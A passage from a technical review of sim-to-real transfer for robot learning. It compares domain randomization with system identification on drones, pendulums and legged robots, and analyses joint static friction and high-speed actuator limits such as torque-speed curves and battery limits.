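For the thrust coefficient, randomization cut the error from 10.7 to 3.5 centimetres and calibration cut it to 2.8, so randomization recovered about 91 percent of calibration's benefit ($\rho=0.91$). For mass, randomization recovered none of the benefit, even though the true mass lay inside the randomized range of 0.91 to 1.69 times the true value. Wrong values of inertia and motor response time did little harm, and randomizing them made the drone slightly less accurate.

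Chen and colleagues do not explain why a wrong thrust coefficient was recoverable and a wrong mass was not. A policy trained on too heavy a drone tends to command too much thrust, while one trained with too high a thrust coefficient tends to produce too little. The error measure also ignores height, where a wrong thrust would show most clearly.

The smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. Wherever the drone could fly with the wrong value, 30 percent randomization worked better around that value than around the correct one. Ranges centred on the correct value extend down to 0.7 times that value and may include drones that are harder to fly. The team also flew only one of three trained networks, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The failures with the wrong mass, and the improvement from randomization when the thrust coefficient was wrong, are too large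 to dismiss on these grounds.

It is easier to test many more combinations in simulation. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to swing up a simulated pendulum and used a second simulated pendulum in place of a real one. The initial guess for both mass and length was 1, while the true values were 2 for mass and 1.5 for length. They varied the number of identification runs from 0 to 50 and the randomization width from 0 to 50 percent, with ten training runs for each combination.

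Scores were negative, and higher was better. Training at the wrong guess gave −771. Randomizing both parameters from 0.3 to 3, a range that includes the truth, gave −749. Training at values estimated from 50 runs gave −337, and estimates from only ten runs gave −344. In this test, randomization improved the score only about 5 percent as much as measurement did. Adding 50 percent randomization to the best estimate lowered the score by about 180 points.

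The estimates did not have to be very accurate. After 50 runs, the distance between the estimated and true parameters had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64.

The gap between 5 and 91 percent is partly due to how widely the parameters varied. The pendulum's mass and length each varied tenfold, while the Crazyflie's thrust coefficient varied by less than a factor of two. Some simulated pendulums were so heavy for their motor that they were hard to control, and every policy trained for the same 75,000 steps, which may have been too few for the widest range. Moderate randomization without any data did help when the true pendulum was further from the first guess. Rizvi and Tomar also point out that their simulator had no structural error, and they would expect randomization to help more if it had.

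*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares policies trained without randomization and with four increasing levels of it. The best level depended on both the task and the learning algorithm, so it is not fixed for a given robot, and a comparison made with one algorithm may not hold for another.

### When a measured model is not enough

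A drone racing experiment gave the opposite result to the Crazyflie experiment. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) estimated the parameters of two racing quadrotors, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, from flights by a human pilot. For each drone, they trained policies on the fitted values alone and with 10, 20 or 30 percent randomization around them. They also trained one general policy on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones. The table gives the average number of gates passed in three real flights of 12 seconds.

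| Training | 3-inch drone | 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted values only | 6 | 10 |
| 10% randomization | 39 | 46 |
| 20% randomization | 35 | 48 |
| 30% randomization | 37 | 42 |
| General policy for both drones | 31 | 46 |

Without randomization, the policies had the highest rewards in simulation but soon missed a gate in reality. Ten percent randomization was enough to fix this and gave the highest real-world reward on both drones. The 5-inch drone passed slightly more gates with 20 percent, because the reward does not measure lap time exactly.

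Several differences could explain why calibration alone was enough for the Crazyflie. Ferede and colleagues' racing drones flew at up to about 12 metres per second, and their policy commanded the four motors directly. The Crazyflie policy output a total thrust and rotation rates, and a separate onboard controller corrected small motor errors. The racing drones' parameters were also estimated from ordinary piloted flights instead of motions chosen to reveal them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

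The general policy comes closest here to randomization without calibration, but the team still used measurements of both drones to choose its randomization ranges. It passed about 80 percent as many gates as the best policy on the 3-inch drone and nearly as many on the 5-inch one. In simulation, policies built for one drone almost always crashed the other, even with 30 percent randomization, because the two drones' ranges did not overlap.

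The team also gave the general policy its recent history, but this did not clearly raise its simulated reward. Giving it the drone's true parameters did not clearly help either, so the limit was probably in the training rather than in what the policy could infer about the drone.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, found that training on a measured model without randomization can work for one task and fail for another on the same robot. Their robot is a cart on a track with a pendulum hinged to it. A policy trained this way kept the real pendulum upright and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. A swing-up policy trained in a similar way broke one of the cart's wheels in less than 2 seconds, because the voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds.

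The team then smoothed the commands with a filter and trained several more swing-up policies. Only one succeeded in the lab, and it had trained with 5 percent randomization of three motor parameters. Policies trained with no randomization failed, as did those trained with 10 percent randomization of four parameters or all parameters. Most of the failed policies had swung the pendulum up in more than 80 percent of runs in noisy simulations.

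As with the drones, a little randomization around a measured model seemed to work better than none or too much. The evidence is weaker than for the drones, because Xu and Tran also changed how gradually they introduced the randomization, and the successful policy had no matched comparison. They treat the result as a limited set of observations.

### Which combinations nobody has compared

The table shows which of the four policies each study tested, including some studies from earlier sections. Tests were on real robots unless marked.

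| Study | Uncalibrated | Uncalibrated, randomized | Calibrated | Calibrated, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, arm pushing a puck | yes | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI, robot hand (2018) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tan and colleagues, Minitaur | yes | pushes only | yes | yes |
| Kaspar and colleagues, peg insertion | no figures | no | yes | yes |
| Xie and colleagues, Laikago | delay only | delay only | yes | yes |
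| Kovalev and colleagues, miniPi | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues, Crazyflie | one parameter at a time | one parameter at a time | yes | yes |
| Ferede and colleagues, racing drones | simulation only | ranges chosen from measurements | yes | yes |
| Xu and Tran, cart and pendulum | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rizvi and Tomar, pendulum | simulation only | simulation only | simulation only | simulation only |

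The evidence is weakest for uncalibrated simulators with randomized parameters, the case that matters most for deciding whether randomization can replace calibration. Peng's puck experiment is the clearest success in this case, but it has no calibrated policy for comparison. The Crazyflie study tested all four policies on real hardware, but with only one parameter wrong at a time and the others calibrated. A simulator model built from a manufacturer's description file may have the wrong friction, armature and delay all at once.

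Recent evidence suggests that an uncalibrated simulator is sometimes good enough for legged robots. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, a real Unitree Go2 walked about as well on flat ground with a policy trained without randomization as with two policies trained with it. All three were trained at or around the simulator's default values. ANYmal had failed with the bare URDF model, and the Go2 may have done better because its default model was already fairly accurate. On wet vinyl, a policy trained with fixed foot friction fell in three of ten trials, while one trained with varied friction never fell. That difference could be due to chance, and it concerns floor friction, which is part of the task rather than the robot.

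Other recent projects combine the two approaches. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) describes extensive randomization of friction, gains and terrain for a legged robot that also handles objects, but still calls accurate torque limits critical for transfer. Calibrating the limits of the knee motors was sufficient. *VIRAL* (2025) similarly reports that the Unitree G1's three-fingered hands needed system identification because of their high gear ratios, whereas the low-geared motors now common in humanoids need it less.

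Work on robot hands also calibrates what can be measured and randomizes what remains uncertain. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) identified the parameters of the servo used in the LEAP hand, but friction was too difficult to measure accurately. It therefore set friction to 10 percent of the maximum torque and randomized heavily around that guess. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), AI coding agents write control programs for a pair of robot hands. Identification reduced the simulated hands' typical joint error from about 3.1 degrees with the manufacturer's model to 0.2 on a fast five-finger grasp left out of the fit. *PyRUA-Dex* then randomized the hands' gains, friction and armature to cover the remaining uncertainty.

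*VIRAL* also reports an ablation that tests policies trained without some or all of its randomization, which covers lighting, colours and materials as well as physical properties. He and Xu, whose survey covers work up to November 2026, note that separating the contributions of randomization and calibration requires matched comparisons. A system like *PyRUA-Dex* already has the manufacturer's model, the identified model and the randomization ranges, so the full design would need three more sets of policies and the robot time to test them.

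## Static friction in the joints

Static friction in a joint is harder to randomize or infer than mass or motor strength, because it prevents any motion until the motor's torque exceeds a threshold. A joint with too much inertia, by contrast, still moves a little under a small torque.

### Sticking, break-away and stick-slip

Friction in a joint at rest has no fixed value. It cancels whatever torque the motor and the load apply, up to a limit called the break-away torque, $\tau_s$. Beyond that limit the joint starts to move and the friction drops, because the rough spots on the two surfaces no longer interlock as deeply. This drop is called the Stribeck effect. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators*, treat friction as a budget, the largest torque available to oppose motion at a given joint speed:

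$$\tau_{\max}(\dot q)=\tau_c+(\tau_s-\tau_c)\,e^{-|\dot q/v_s|^{\alpha}}+d\,|\dot q|$$

At rest, the maximum friction torque is $\tau_s$. As the joint speeds up, the middle term shrinks toward zero, leaving Coulomb and viscous friction. The speed $v_s$ determines how quickly the term shrinks, and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve.

At each time step $\Delta t$, their simulator computes the friction torque that would bring the joint to rest by the end of the step,

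$$\tau_{\text{stop}}=-\Big(\frac{I}{\Delta t}\,\dot q+\tau_m+\tau_e\Big)$$

where $I$ is the joint's inertia, $\tau_m$ the motor torque and $\tau_e$ the torque from gravity and other loads. If the budget covers $\tau_{\text{stop}}$, the joint stops or stays still. If not, the simulator applies the whole budget against the motion. For an unloaded joint at rest with a budget of 0.4 newton-metres, a motor torque of 0.3 does nothing, while a torque of 0.6 leaves 0.2 to accelerate the joint.

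According to Duclusaud and colleagues, the common simulators MuJoCo and Isaac Gym use a simpler friction model that combines a constant term with viscous friction, so starting a joint takes no more torque than keeping it moving slowly. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes NVIDIA's newer training framework, which offers this kind of constant friction and a second model with a separate threshold for starting to move.

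The difference matters when the joint moves slowly. Suppose $\tau_s$ is 0.6 newton-metres, $\tau_c$ is 0.4 and the stiffness gain $k_p$ is 20 newton-metres per radian, and the target angle moves slowly forward. The joint sticks until the target is 0.03 radians ahead. Friction then drops, and the excess torque accelerates the joint forward. Without damping, the joint jumps 0.02 radians (1.1 degrees) and sticks again until the target has moved another 0.02 radians. This jerky motion is called stick-slip. With $\tau_s$ equal to $\tau_c$, the simulated joint would lag behind the target but follow it without these jumps.

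### The dead zone

Without a load, a PD-controlled joint at rest starts to move only when

$$|\hat q-q|>\frac{\tau_s}{k_p}$$

The range of errors below this threshold is the dead zone. Hu and colleagues measured friction of 0.442 and 0.048 newton-metres on two different legged robots. With an illustrative $k_p$ of 20, the higher value gives a dead zone of 0.022 radians, or about 1.3 degrees, on either side of the joint's position, and the lower value gives about 0.14 degrees. When the target reverses, it has to cross the dead zone on both sides, so the joint with more friction loses about 2.5 degrees of motion at every reversal. A steady load shifts the dead zone to a different range of errors but doesn't remove it.

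Raising $k_p$ to 80 would shrink the larger dead zone to 0.3 degrees, but stiff joints cause other problems. Trotting policies with stiff joints failed on the Laikago, and *Tune to Learn* found significantly larger differences between simulated and real motion with stiff, heavily damped gains in all three of its test conditions.

Another option is to let small commands add up. *IndustReal* (2023), a study of assembly with a Franka arm, traced most of the mismatch between simulation and reality to nonlinear friction and imperfect gravity compensation. Its policies output small changes in the hand's position. If the controller adds each change to the current position, a change too small to overcome friction leaves the arm where it was, and the policy can repeat the same command indefinitely. *IndustReal* instead adds each change to the previous target. For a single joint, three commands of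 0.5 degrees would put the target 1.5 degrees ahead of the stuck position, which exceeds a dead zone of 1.3 degrees.

The team trained a reaching policy in an ideal simulator and then tested it with 0.15 newton-metres of friction in every joint. With accumulated targets, the error stayed at about 2 millimetres, and was about the same on the real arm. Franka's own controller left an error of 4.45 millimetres. The task needed neither a friction measurement nor friction randomization, but it was slow, which gave the arm time to correct itself. Accumulated targets can run far ahead of the arm when the hand presses against something, so the team developed a version that limits the accumulation.

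### What a stuck joint reveals

Memory is little help while the joint is stuck. If the motor applies 0.3 newton-metres and nothing moves, the recorded angles would be the same whether the break-away torque was 0.442 newton-metres or 2. The policy can infer only that the break-away torque is at least 0.3. The angles also contain no information about inertia, damping or delay. The estimator in the earlier one-line example, which divides the observed movement by the command, would return an actuator strength of zero, and computing the next command would require dividing by zero.

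The joint becomes informative at break-away, when the applied torque equals $\tau_s$. To reach that point, the policy may have to push harder than the task requires. A walking robot often reaches break-away anyway, because its joints reverse during every stride. Its history therefore alternates between informative and uninformative moments. An arm making small corrections near its target may provide almost no information.

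### A hexapod with sealed joints

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose joint friction determined whether a policy could walk. The robot, Lenovo's six-legged Saturn Lite, has three joints per leg, with rubber seals to keep out water. It weighs 32 kg, while the Unitree Go1 weighs 12 kg and has similar joint torques.

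The team trained a policy with Rapid Motor Adaptation. Training included the usual randomization of armature, damping, PD gains, motor strength, payload and floor friction, but no static friction in the joints. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.

Hu and colleagues first tried an actuator network. The robot could only walk backwards, so they recorded that and trained a network to predict each joint's measured torque from its current angle and its angles and speeds over the last three time steps. With a new policy trained on this motor model, the robot could walk forwards unsteadily on flat ground but couldn't climb stairs. They suspect that the recordings, which contained only backward walking on a flat floor, were too narrow.

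They then moved a lower-leg motor from each robot in a sine wave, with no load attached, and fitted its inertia and friction.

| Lower-leg motor | Go1 | Saturn Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia (kg m²) | 0.0121 | 0.0145 |
| Viscous friction (newton-metre-seconds per radian) | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| Static friction (newton-metres) | 0.048 | 0.442 |
| Static friction as a share of maximum torque | 0.13% | 0.98% |

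The inertias are similar and the viscous friction differs by a factor of two, but Saturn Lite has nine times as much static friction. Removing the seals cut the static friction by 70 percent, but the team kept them because the robot had to be waterproof.

A PD controller commands its maximum torque only when the error is large. Near the target it commands very little, so friction of even 1 percent of maximum torque can exceed the entire commanded torque.

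### Why the measured value stopped training

Adding the measured friction to the simulator initially made the results worse. The simulated robot stood still throughout training, even when the team compensated for the friction by hand in the policy's commands. Hu and colleagues suggest that friction filtered out the random commands a policy uses to explore early in training.

The dead zone could explain how this happens. Suppose the random target angles are normally distributed around the joint's position with a standard deviation of 1 degree. With a dead zone of 0.14 degrees, 89 percent of them would move an unloaded joint. With a dead zone of 1.3 degrees, only about 20 percent would, most of them only slightly. If nearly every command has the same result, the rewards barely indicate which commands are better. In practice, exploration can use larger targets, but on a heavy robot with stiff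 joints these can hit the torque limit, the problem Morgenstein and colleagues describe. They cite Hu's paper as evidence that a realistic simulator can impede learning.

The team next tried adding friction after the policy had learned to walk. Adding it all at once failed. Adding it in small steps produced a policy that made the real robot shake so badly it could barely stand. UWLab recommends a similar gradual shift for its industrial arms, so whether the method works may depend on the robot.

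The method that worked was to randomize static friction from 0 to 1.2 times the measured value, or up to about 0.53 newton-metres. If the draws are uniform, a third of them fall below 40 percent of the measured value, so the policy can learn to walk on robots with low friction and extend the gait to those with more. Hu and colleagues also expected the wide range to help as the joints wear, but they did not test this.

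They compared the three main methods in Webots, a second simulator, and on the real robot.

| Training | In Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, no static friction | Best performance | Walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
| Actuator network | Moved abnormally and eventually failed | Walked forwards unsteadily on flat ground, could not climb stairs |
| Randomized, static friction included | Jittered and jumped, but went up and down stairs | Walked steadily on flat ground and climbed stairs |

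The policy that did best in Webots did worst on the robot. Testing in a second simulator is a common check before using hardware, but it cannot reveal a property missing from the first simulator if the second lacks it too. The Webots result did make a simple programming error in the policy's inputs or outputs unlikely.

### What measurement contributed

Randomization failed on Saturn Lite as long as the randomized parameters did not include static friction. Varying the other parameters could not reproduce its effect. Viscous friction comes closest, but it is zero when a joint is at rest, so no damping value makes the joint stick.

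Measurement showed the team which parameter was missing and roughly how large it was. If they had borrowed the Go1's friction and randomized from 0 to 1.2 times that value, the range would have ended at 0.058 newton-metres, less than a seventh of the true friction. But they only needed to know that static friction should be randomized and roughly how large it could be. A guess of 0 to 0.5 newton-metres would have given nearly the same range as the measurement, and the policy might have worked just as well.

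The most accurate friction value was also a poor one to train with. The final policy needed a training range that included the measured value and extended to lower friction. This is evidence against training only at the calibrated value on this robot, but not against using calibration to choose the range.

The study has several weaknesses. Its friction model has no separate break-away level because the team assumed for simplicity that static and sliding friction were equal. The parameter they call static friction is therefore Coulomb friction in the terms used earlier. The hardware results mostly describe how the robot walked, without success rates or speeds for each method. Removing the seals and running the original policy again would have tested the explanation more directly. If the robot had then walked forwards, friction would almost certainly have been the cause.

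The actuator network's narrow training data also put it at a disadvantage, so its failure on stairs is weak evidence about such networks in general. The motors were unloaded during the measurement, whereas a standing robot's legs must support 32 kg.

### Friction that depends on load and history

Load can change friction considerably. Duclusaud and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum attached to a servo. They held the motor torque constant and moved the pendulum by hand to find the highest and lowest positions at which it would stay put. The wider the range of torques at which it stays put, the greater the friction, and this range grew with the load. Gear teeth have to slide against each other, and a heavier load presses them together harder. The simplest way to include this is to add a term to the friction budget:

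$$\tau_{\max}=\tau_c+d\,|\dot q|+K_l\,|\tau_m-\tau_e|$$

When the motor holds a weight still, $\tau_m$ and $\tau_e$ have opposite signs, so their difference is about twice the load. If $K_l$ were 0.05, a load of 10 newton-metres would add 1 newton-metre of friction. A joint with 0.442 newton-metres of friction when unloaded would then have 1.442, and its dead zone at a $k_p$ of 20 would grow from 1.3 to 4.1 degrees. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an unloaded test could underestimate the friction in a standing leg.

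Duclusaud and colleagues fitted six friction models to four servos, two with spur gears and two with harmonic drives. They recorded about 100 six-second motions per servo, used three quarters for fitting and tested the models on the rest. The simplest model had only Coulomb and viscous friction. The next three added the Stribeck effect, load dependence or both. The fifth also let friction differ depending on whether the motor drives the load or the load drives the motor, and the sixth added a term that grows with the square of the load.

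For each servo, the best model reduced the position error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 compared with the simplest. For one harmonic drive, adding load dependence alone gave nearly all the benefit, while the model of the other improved with every added effect. The team then built two arms with two joints each, and on both, the best model had less than half the error of the simplest. On the arm with spur gears, however, the model with direction-dependent friction did no better than a simpler one, although it had fitted the single servos better. The team attributes this to overfitting.

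They did not train any policies, so these results concern simulator accuracy, not transfer. Their models also leave out temperature and dwell time (how long a joint has been at rest), which can affect the torque needed to start it. For geared robot fingers, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) models the motor's torque and speed limits, then randomizes these along with friction and torque ripple to cover variation in manufacturing, temperature and load. *PyRUA-Dex* fitted each finger joint's friction and armature to motions at 10, 50 and 150 degrees per second, because using a range of speeds helps separate the two.

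Friction can also depend on how the joint has just moved. *Physics-informed Machine Learning for Static Friction Modeling in Robotic Manipulators* (2025) distinguishes static friction models, such as the Stribeck curve, from dynamic ones. ("Static" here describes the type of model, not friction in a stuck joint.) LuGre, a well-known dynamic model, treats the surfaces as covered in tiny bristles that bend before they slip. Because it tracks how far the bristles have bent, it can reproduce hysteresis. In *Learning Transferable Friction Models and LuGre Identification via Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ozmen, Hespanha and Byl (2025) combine established friction models of this kind with learned components. They report that the resulting models, trained on small and noisy datasets, predict friction much more accurately than the simplified models common in simulators and also work on systems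 not used in training.

*Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that accelerating a light robot finger pulled by tendons takes far less force than overcoming friction. Treating the motor as an ideal source of torque therefore gives a large error, and slack in the tendon adds to it. The network for muscle-driven robots mentioned earlier handles hysteresis by taking a history of joint positions and control signals as input.

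### Randomizing the form of the error

When engineers don't know the form of the friction, they can randomize that too. Cha and colleagues argue that ordinary parameter randomization cannot produce Stribeck friction or the hysteresis of a harmonic drive if the simulator has no equation for them. At the start of each episode, they create a small neural network with random weights that takes the robot's state as input and adds up to 50 newton-metres of torque at each joint. The network stays fixed for the whole episode, so the same state produces the same extra torque each time, unlike forces redrawn at every time step.

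They tested policies in simulation for TOCABI, a robot whose harmonic drives have a 100:1 ratio, at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. The table gives the average speed in metres per second.

| Training | Normal joints | High damping and friction | Added joint springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized parameters | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random networks | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

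High damping and friction slowed the policy trained on randomized parameters by about 60 percent, but slowed the policies trained with random forces and random networks by only about 13 percent each. The networks' clearest advantage was with the springs, which were not part of any policy's training.

On the real robot, all three methods tracked commands about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, all the policies trained on randomized parameters fell, some of those trained with random forces succeeded, and all of those trained with random networks succeeded. This test was more about soft ground than joint friction. Random networks may also imitate sticking poorly. Static friction matters most when a joint is at rest, but the extra torque varies smoothly with the robot's state and is designed to be zero when the robot is at rest in its default posture with no contact or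 commands.

### Cancelling friction on the robot

Instead of teaching the policy about friction, Yamamori and colleagues cancel it in the motor controller. They add a disturbance observer, which compares the commanded torque with the torque that the joint's motion would require without friction:

$$\hat\tau_d=\text{low-pass filter of }\big[\tau-(J\,\ddot q+d\,\dot q)\big]$$

Here $J$ and $d$ are the joint's nominal inertia and damping. If the joint is stuck, the bracket equals the whole commanded torque. The controller treats this as a disturbance and compensates for it, so the torque builds up until the joint moves.

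A servo with a 99:1 gearbox, following a slow sine wave, deviated from the simulated motion by an average of 0.049 radians with the factory controller and 0.033 with a tuned PD controller. Yamamori's controller reduced this to 0.0026 without the observer and 0.0018 with it, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the controller. The observer helped more on a seven-joint arm, where a policy moved the hand along a figure of eight. The hand deviated from the simulated path by 37 millimetres with the factory controller, 2.6 with Yamamori's controller without the observer, and 1.3 with the observer.

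The team also tried ASAP's learned correction on the arm. It required larger commands, which destabilized training, and the resulting policy was not much better than the factory controller.

Cancelling friction still takes some calibration. The team fitted the motor's torque constant, inertia and damping from a swinging pendulum, but the fit can be coarse because the controller corrects the remaining error as the robot moves. The method also needs access to the motor's current command, and the team didn't compare it with other controllers when demonstrating it on a walking humanoid.

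### Friction between the robot and an object

Friction on an object the robot handles follows the same physics as friction in its joints. In *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task*, Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues (2017) trained a Baxter robot to rotate a tool held between two fingers. The robot swings its arm and loosens or tightens its grip so that the tool slips to the right angle and then sticks there. Their simulator included static, Coulomb and viscous friction, and they varied friction by 10 percent and added random delays during training.

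The real robot reached the target angle in 28 of 30 trials with the tool used for the simulator and in 25 of 30 with another tool with unmeasured friction. In simulation, the policy succeeded about 40 percent of the time when Coulomb friction changed by 250 to 500 percent. A camera tracked the tool, so the policy could correct a slip that went too far or not far enough. The team did not train a policy without the friction noise, so the robustness may come more from the camera feedback than from randomization.

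*A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to push objects across the floor. The policy handled new combinations of mass and friction as long as the resistance to sliding stayed within the training range, but failures rose sharply beyond it. On a level floor, this resistance is the object's weight times its friction coefficient, so a heavy, slippery box can resist as much as a light, rough one. Randomization for pushing therefore has to cover the range of sliding resistance, but it can leave out some combinations of mass and friction.

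## Why fast motion and large accelerations demand a better model

Static friction causes the most trouble when a joint moves slowly, but errors in inertia and delay matter most when it moves fast. An error too small to notice when a robot walks can make the same robot fall when it runs or jumps.

### How the errors grow with speed

Suppose a joint swings by an angle $A$ to either side of its middle position, $f$ times a second:

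$$q=A\sin(2\pi f t)$$

When a joint moves sinusoidally with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, its speed peaks at $A(2\pi f)$ and its acceleration at $A(2\pi f)^2$. If the simulator leaves out a delay $T$, the real joint lags the simulated one by up to about $A(2\pi f)\,T$. If the simulated inertia is too low by $\Delta I$, the real joint needs up to $\Delta I\,A(2\pi f)^2$ of extra torque to make the same movement.

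For Tytan, Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a delay of 7.5 milliseconds and a hip armature of 0.106 kg m². The motor and its firmware account for only 0.025 kg m² of that armature, so an engineer who relied on the motor data would underestimate it by 0.081 kg m². The table shows how this error and ignoring the delay affect a swing of 0.3 radians (17 degrees).

| Swings per second | Peak speed (radians per second) | Shift due to delay (radians) | Missing torque (newton-metres) |
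|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.014 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.028 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.057 | 15.3 |

Going from 1 to 4 hertz multiplies the shift by 4 and the missing torque by 16. An error in viscous friction grows in proportion to frequency, as the shift does, while an error in Coulomb friction does not grow at all. Saturn Lite's joint friction of 0.44 newton-metres would equal nearly half the missing torque at 1 hertz but only 3 percent of it at 4 hertz. A robot can also go faster by taking longer steps, which increases the errors less, since doubling $A$ only doubles the shift and the missing torque.

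Fast motion also leaves less time for feedback to correct errors. A policy that runs 50 times a second sends 50 commands during one swing at 1 hertz, but only 12 or 13 at 4 hertz.

### Step frequency and randomization

Bjelonic and colleagues argue that randomization would have to grow with step frequency, so they treat the speed a robot can reach as a sensitive measure of its reality gap. Their evidence is a plot of how one Tytan hip motor follows target angles at different frequencies, with a band showing the effect of uncertainty in the measured inertias. The plot shows how a joint's response depends on its inertia, but it does not test randomization.

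The joint equation does support the argument, though. Leaving out Coulomb friction, delay and the leg's own inertia, a PD-controlled joint lags behind a swinging target by an angle $\varphi$, measured as a part of the full 360-degree cycle:

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{(d+k_d)\,\omega}{k_p-I\omega^2},\qquad \omega=2\pi f$$

With Tytan's walking gains ($k_p=60$, $k_d=2$) and its fitted hip damping of 0.17, a joint with an inertia of 0.025 kg m² lags its position target by 13.0 degrees of phase at 1 hertz, and one with an inertia of 0.106 kg m² lags by 13.7 degrees, a difference of 2 milliseconds. At 4 hertz the lags are 51 and 97 degrees, a difference of 32 milliseconds, because 4 hertz is just above the higher-inertia joint's resonant frequency.

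Although randomization must cover the same range of inertias at every speed, behaviour differs more across that range at higher speeds. A policy trained on all these joints barely has to compromise at 1 hertz, but at 4 hertz it must handle joints that respond an eighth of a cycle apart. A policy with memory could distinguish the joints more easily at the higher frequency, but a jump may end before the policy can use what it has learned.

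Delay is probably the easier of the two errors to randomize because it is a single number for the whole robot. The Laikago's trotting policy worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds after training with delays of up to 20.

### Limits that appear only at high effort

Some errors appear abruptly, and only at high speed. A turning motor generates a voltage, called back-EMF, that opposes its supply, and only the remaining voltage can drive current through the coils. The motor can therefore deliver less torque at high speed, a limit engineers describe with a torque-speed curve. In the table above, the swing at 4 hertz peaks at 7.5 radians per second, close to ANYmal's maximum joint speed of 8.5. At 1 hertz the joint stays far below the limit, so a walking test would not reveal a mistake in how the limit is modeled.

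The battery sets another limit. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so for a swing of fixed amplitude, the power needed to accelerate an inertia grows with the cube of the frequency. Accelerating Tytan's fitted hip armature alone takes up to 1.2 watts at 1 hertz and 76 watts at 4 hertz.

When Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run, the policy reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but peaked near 3 on the robot, where the battery cut off at 32 amperes, or about 1.5 kilowatts at 48 volts. The team concludes that the robot was limited by its hardware rather than by the model. The hardware did limit the top speed, but the simulator overestimated that speed by about a third because it had no battery limit. PACE could not have found this limit from its recording, since legs swinging freely at up to 2 hertz draw far less power. The team plans to add voltage and current limits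 to the fit.

### Running and backflips on Spot

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted torque limits from recordings of Spot running. The robot is a 33 kg quadruped made by Boston Dynamics, whose own controller has a top speed of 1.6 metres per second. A policy trained without the fitted model sustained 3.7 metres per second. In early tests, the motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly and the joints overshot.

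The team measured the communication delay, added 5 milliseconds of it to the simulator, and used CMA-ES to fit eight parameters. Two were friction values, one for the hips and one for the knees, and the other six described the knee's torque-speed curve. Like Dao and Fern, they compared distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and commands using the Wasserstein distance. They also used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two data sets after mapping them into a higher-dimensional space. The recordings included running at 4 metres per second, the kind of motion the model had to predict.

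According to the fit, the knee can produce its full torque of 97 newton-metres only up to 9.5 radians per second, and it produces none at 25 radians per second. If the torque falls in a straight line between those speeds, about 31 newton-metres remain at 20 radians per second, where a simulator with a constant torque limit would still allow 97.

A policy trained with the fitted values sustained 5.2 metres per second, 40 percent faster than before. It could also use gaits in which all four feet leave the ground at once, which had previously failed on the robot. The team also changed the reward weights slightly, so the model may not explain all of the improvement. During training, they varied terrain, floor friction, body mass and pushes, but not joint friction, PD gains or torque limits. The comparison therefore shows that calibration helps fast running, but not whether randomizing those last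 three quantities would have worked as well.

Miller and colleagues did not simulate Spot's power limiter, which reduces the motor torques when the motors' combined power demand is too high. As a result, both policies had trouble swinging the legs forward at 4 metres per second, although the one trained on the fitted model was steadier.

Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, found that Miller's model was good enough for most of the movements they taught Spot but not for a continuous backflip. They added the power limiter and a more detailed motor model:

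$$\tau_{\text{out}}=\eta\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{in}}}{1+k|\tau_{\text{in}}|}-I\alpha\right)-K_c\tanh(s\omega)-K_v\,\omega$$

Here $\tau_{\text{in}}$ is the model's input torque, $\alpha$ is the joint's acceleration and $\omega$ is its speed. The fraction describes magnetic saturation, which makes each extra ampere produce less torque at high current. $I$ is the rotor's inertia, and the last two terms are Coulomb and viscous friction, with $s$ smoothing the change of sign. The efficiency $\eta$ accounts for transmission losses, and its value depends on whether the motor drives the joint or the joint drives the motor.

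Most of the constants came from the manufacturer. The team estimated the efficiencies from torques recorded during backflips and other dynamic manoeuvres, then randomized the efficiencies over the range of estimates. Calibration and randomization again worked together, but only after the engineers had added the missing equations.

### Cartwheels with the wrong armature

ZEST also trained two humanoids, the 100 kg Atlas and Unitree's G1, to copy movements from motion capture, video and animation. Both robots turned cartwheels, and Atlas did forward rolls and a short breakdance. The G1 climbed a 0.75-metre box in all five attempts, and could still climb it with a 2 kg payload on its torso.

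During training, Sleiman and colleagues varied floor friction, the bounciness of contacts, link masses (by 10 percent), sensor noise, starting poses and pushes, but not delay or armature. They kept the ranges moderate because excessive variation can make a policy too cautious or too aggressive. In simulation, delay harmed performance more than any other disturbance they tested, but the policy still performed acceptably with delays of up to three control steps.

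Sleiman and colleagues took more care over the armature. Motors drive some of the humanoids' joints through rods, so the armature inertia at those joints depends on the linkage. The team calculated it for one typical posture, kept it fixed during training, and used it to set the PD gains.

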